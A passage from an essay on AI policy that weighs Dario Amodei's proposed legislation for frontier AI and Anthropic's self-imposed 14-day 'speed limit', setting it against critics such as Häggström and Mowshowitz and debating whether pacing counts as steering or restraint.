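The second step had produced no law. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out. Three of them concern checking:

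- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use one internally
- compulsory tests, with power for regulators to block a model
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company

The other two concern speed. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators would also block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He did not say what those levels should be. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter rules.

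According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, such a law might have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. Casar said they had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

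The third step had barely started. Amodei welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. That might help build trust, but it doesn't affect the pace of development.

Besides delaying its next model by at least six weeks, Anthropic applied a short version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the abilities of future models. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

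A fixed wait literally limits speed. If each generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. Generations are now months apart, so a 14-day wait makes little difference. If the gap shrank to a month, the same wait would slow development by up to half. It also gives safety researchers a two-week head start with each model, which is differential development on a very small scale.

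In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how little Anthropic was willing to slow down. He had earlier compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate, and in any case he wanted the car to stop.

The arithmetic supports him on the size of the offer. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei thought useful. The wait at his company is about a fifth as long as the one he thinks the law should require of everyone. This is some of the best evidence for Mechanize's objection, because the fear of falling behind is limiting a developer that wants to steer.

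Häggström's comparison leaves out one benefit of slowing, though. A driver who halves his speed needs about a quarter of the braking distance, so he may stop at the edge if he sees it in time. Whether pacing helps therefore depends on whether the evaluators notice a danger and have the power to stop the company. METR can publish what it finds, but under the present arrangements Anthropic still decides whether to stop.

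### Is pacing steering or restraint?

Pacing uses restraint to steer. Embedded evaluators can steer a technology by influencing its safeguards, without necessarily delaying it. A waiting period is restraint, since it slows development whether or not anyone finds a problem. A rule that blocks a more capable model until safety catches up is both steering and restraint, because it delays capabilities so that progress in safety comes first. Bostrom's original proposal for differential development also combined the two, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted some restraint.

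Whether someone who believes in inevitability can accept pacing depends on what they think is inevitable. Mechanize's founders can't call pacing futile, since they allow that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They can only argue that delay would do more harm than good, which depends on the technology's benefits and dangers. Someone who thinks the date is fixed must reject both pacing and haste, since neither could change it. Kurzweil could accept a good deal of pacing, since he has supported rules on particular designs, though he would want rivals to accept the same rules.

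Amodei's position is less clear. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his objection is to pausing alone, and an enforceable treaty could remove it. If he wouldn't, he opposes a pause because of the benefits and his confidence in safety, which he would have to defend even if nobody else were racing.
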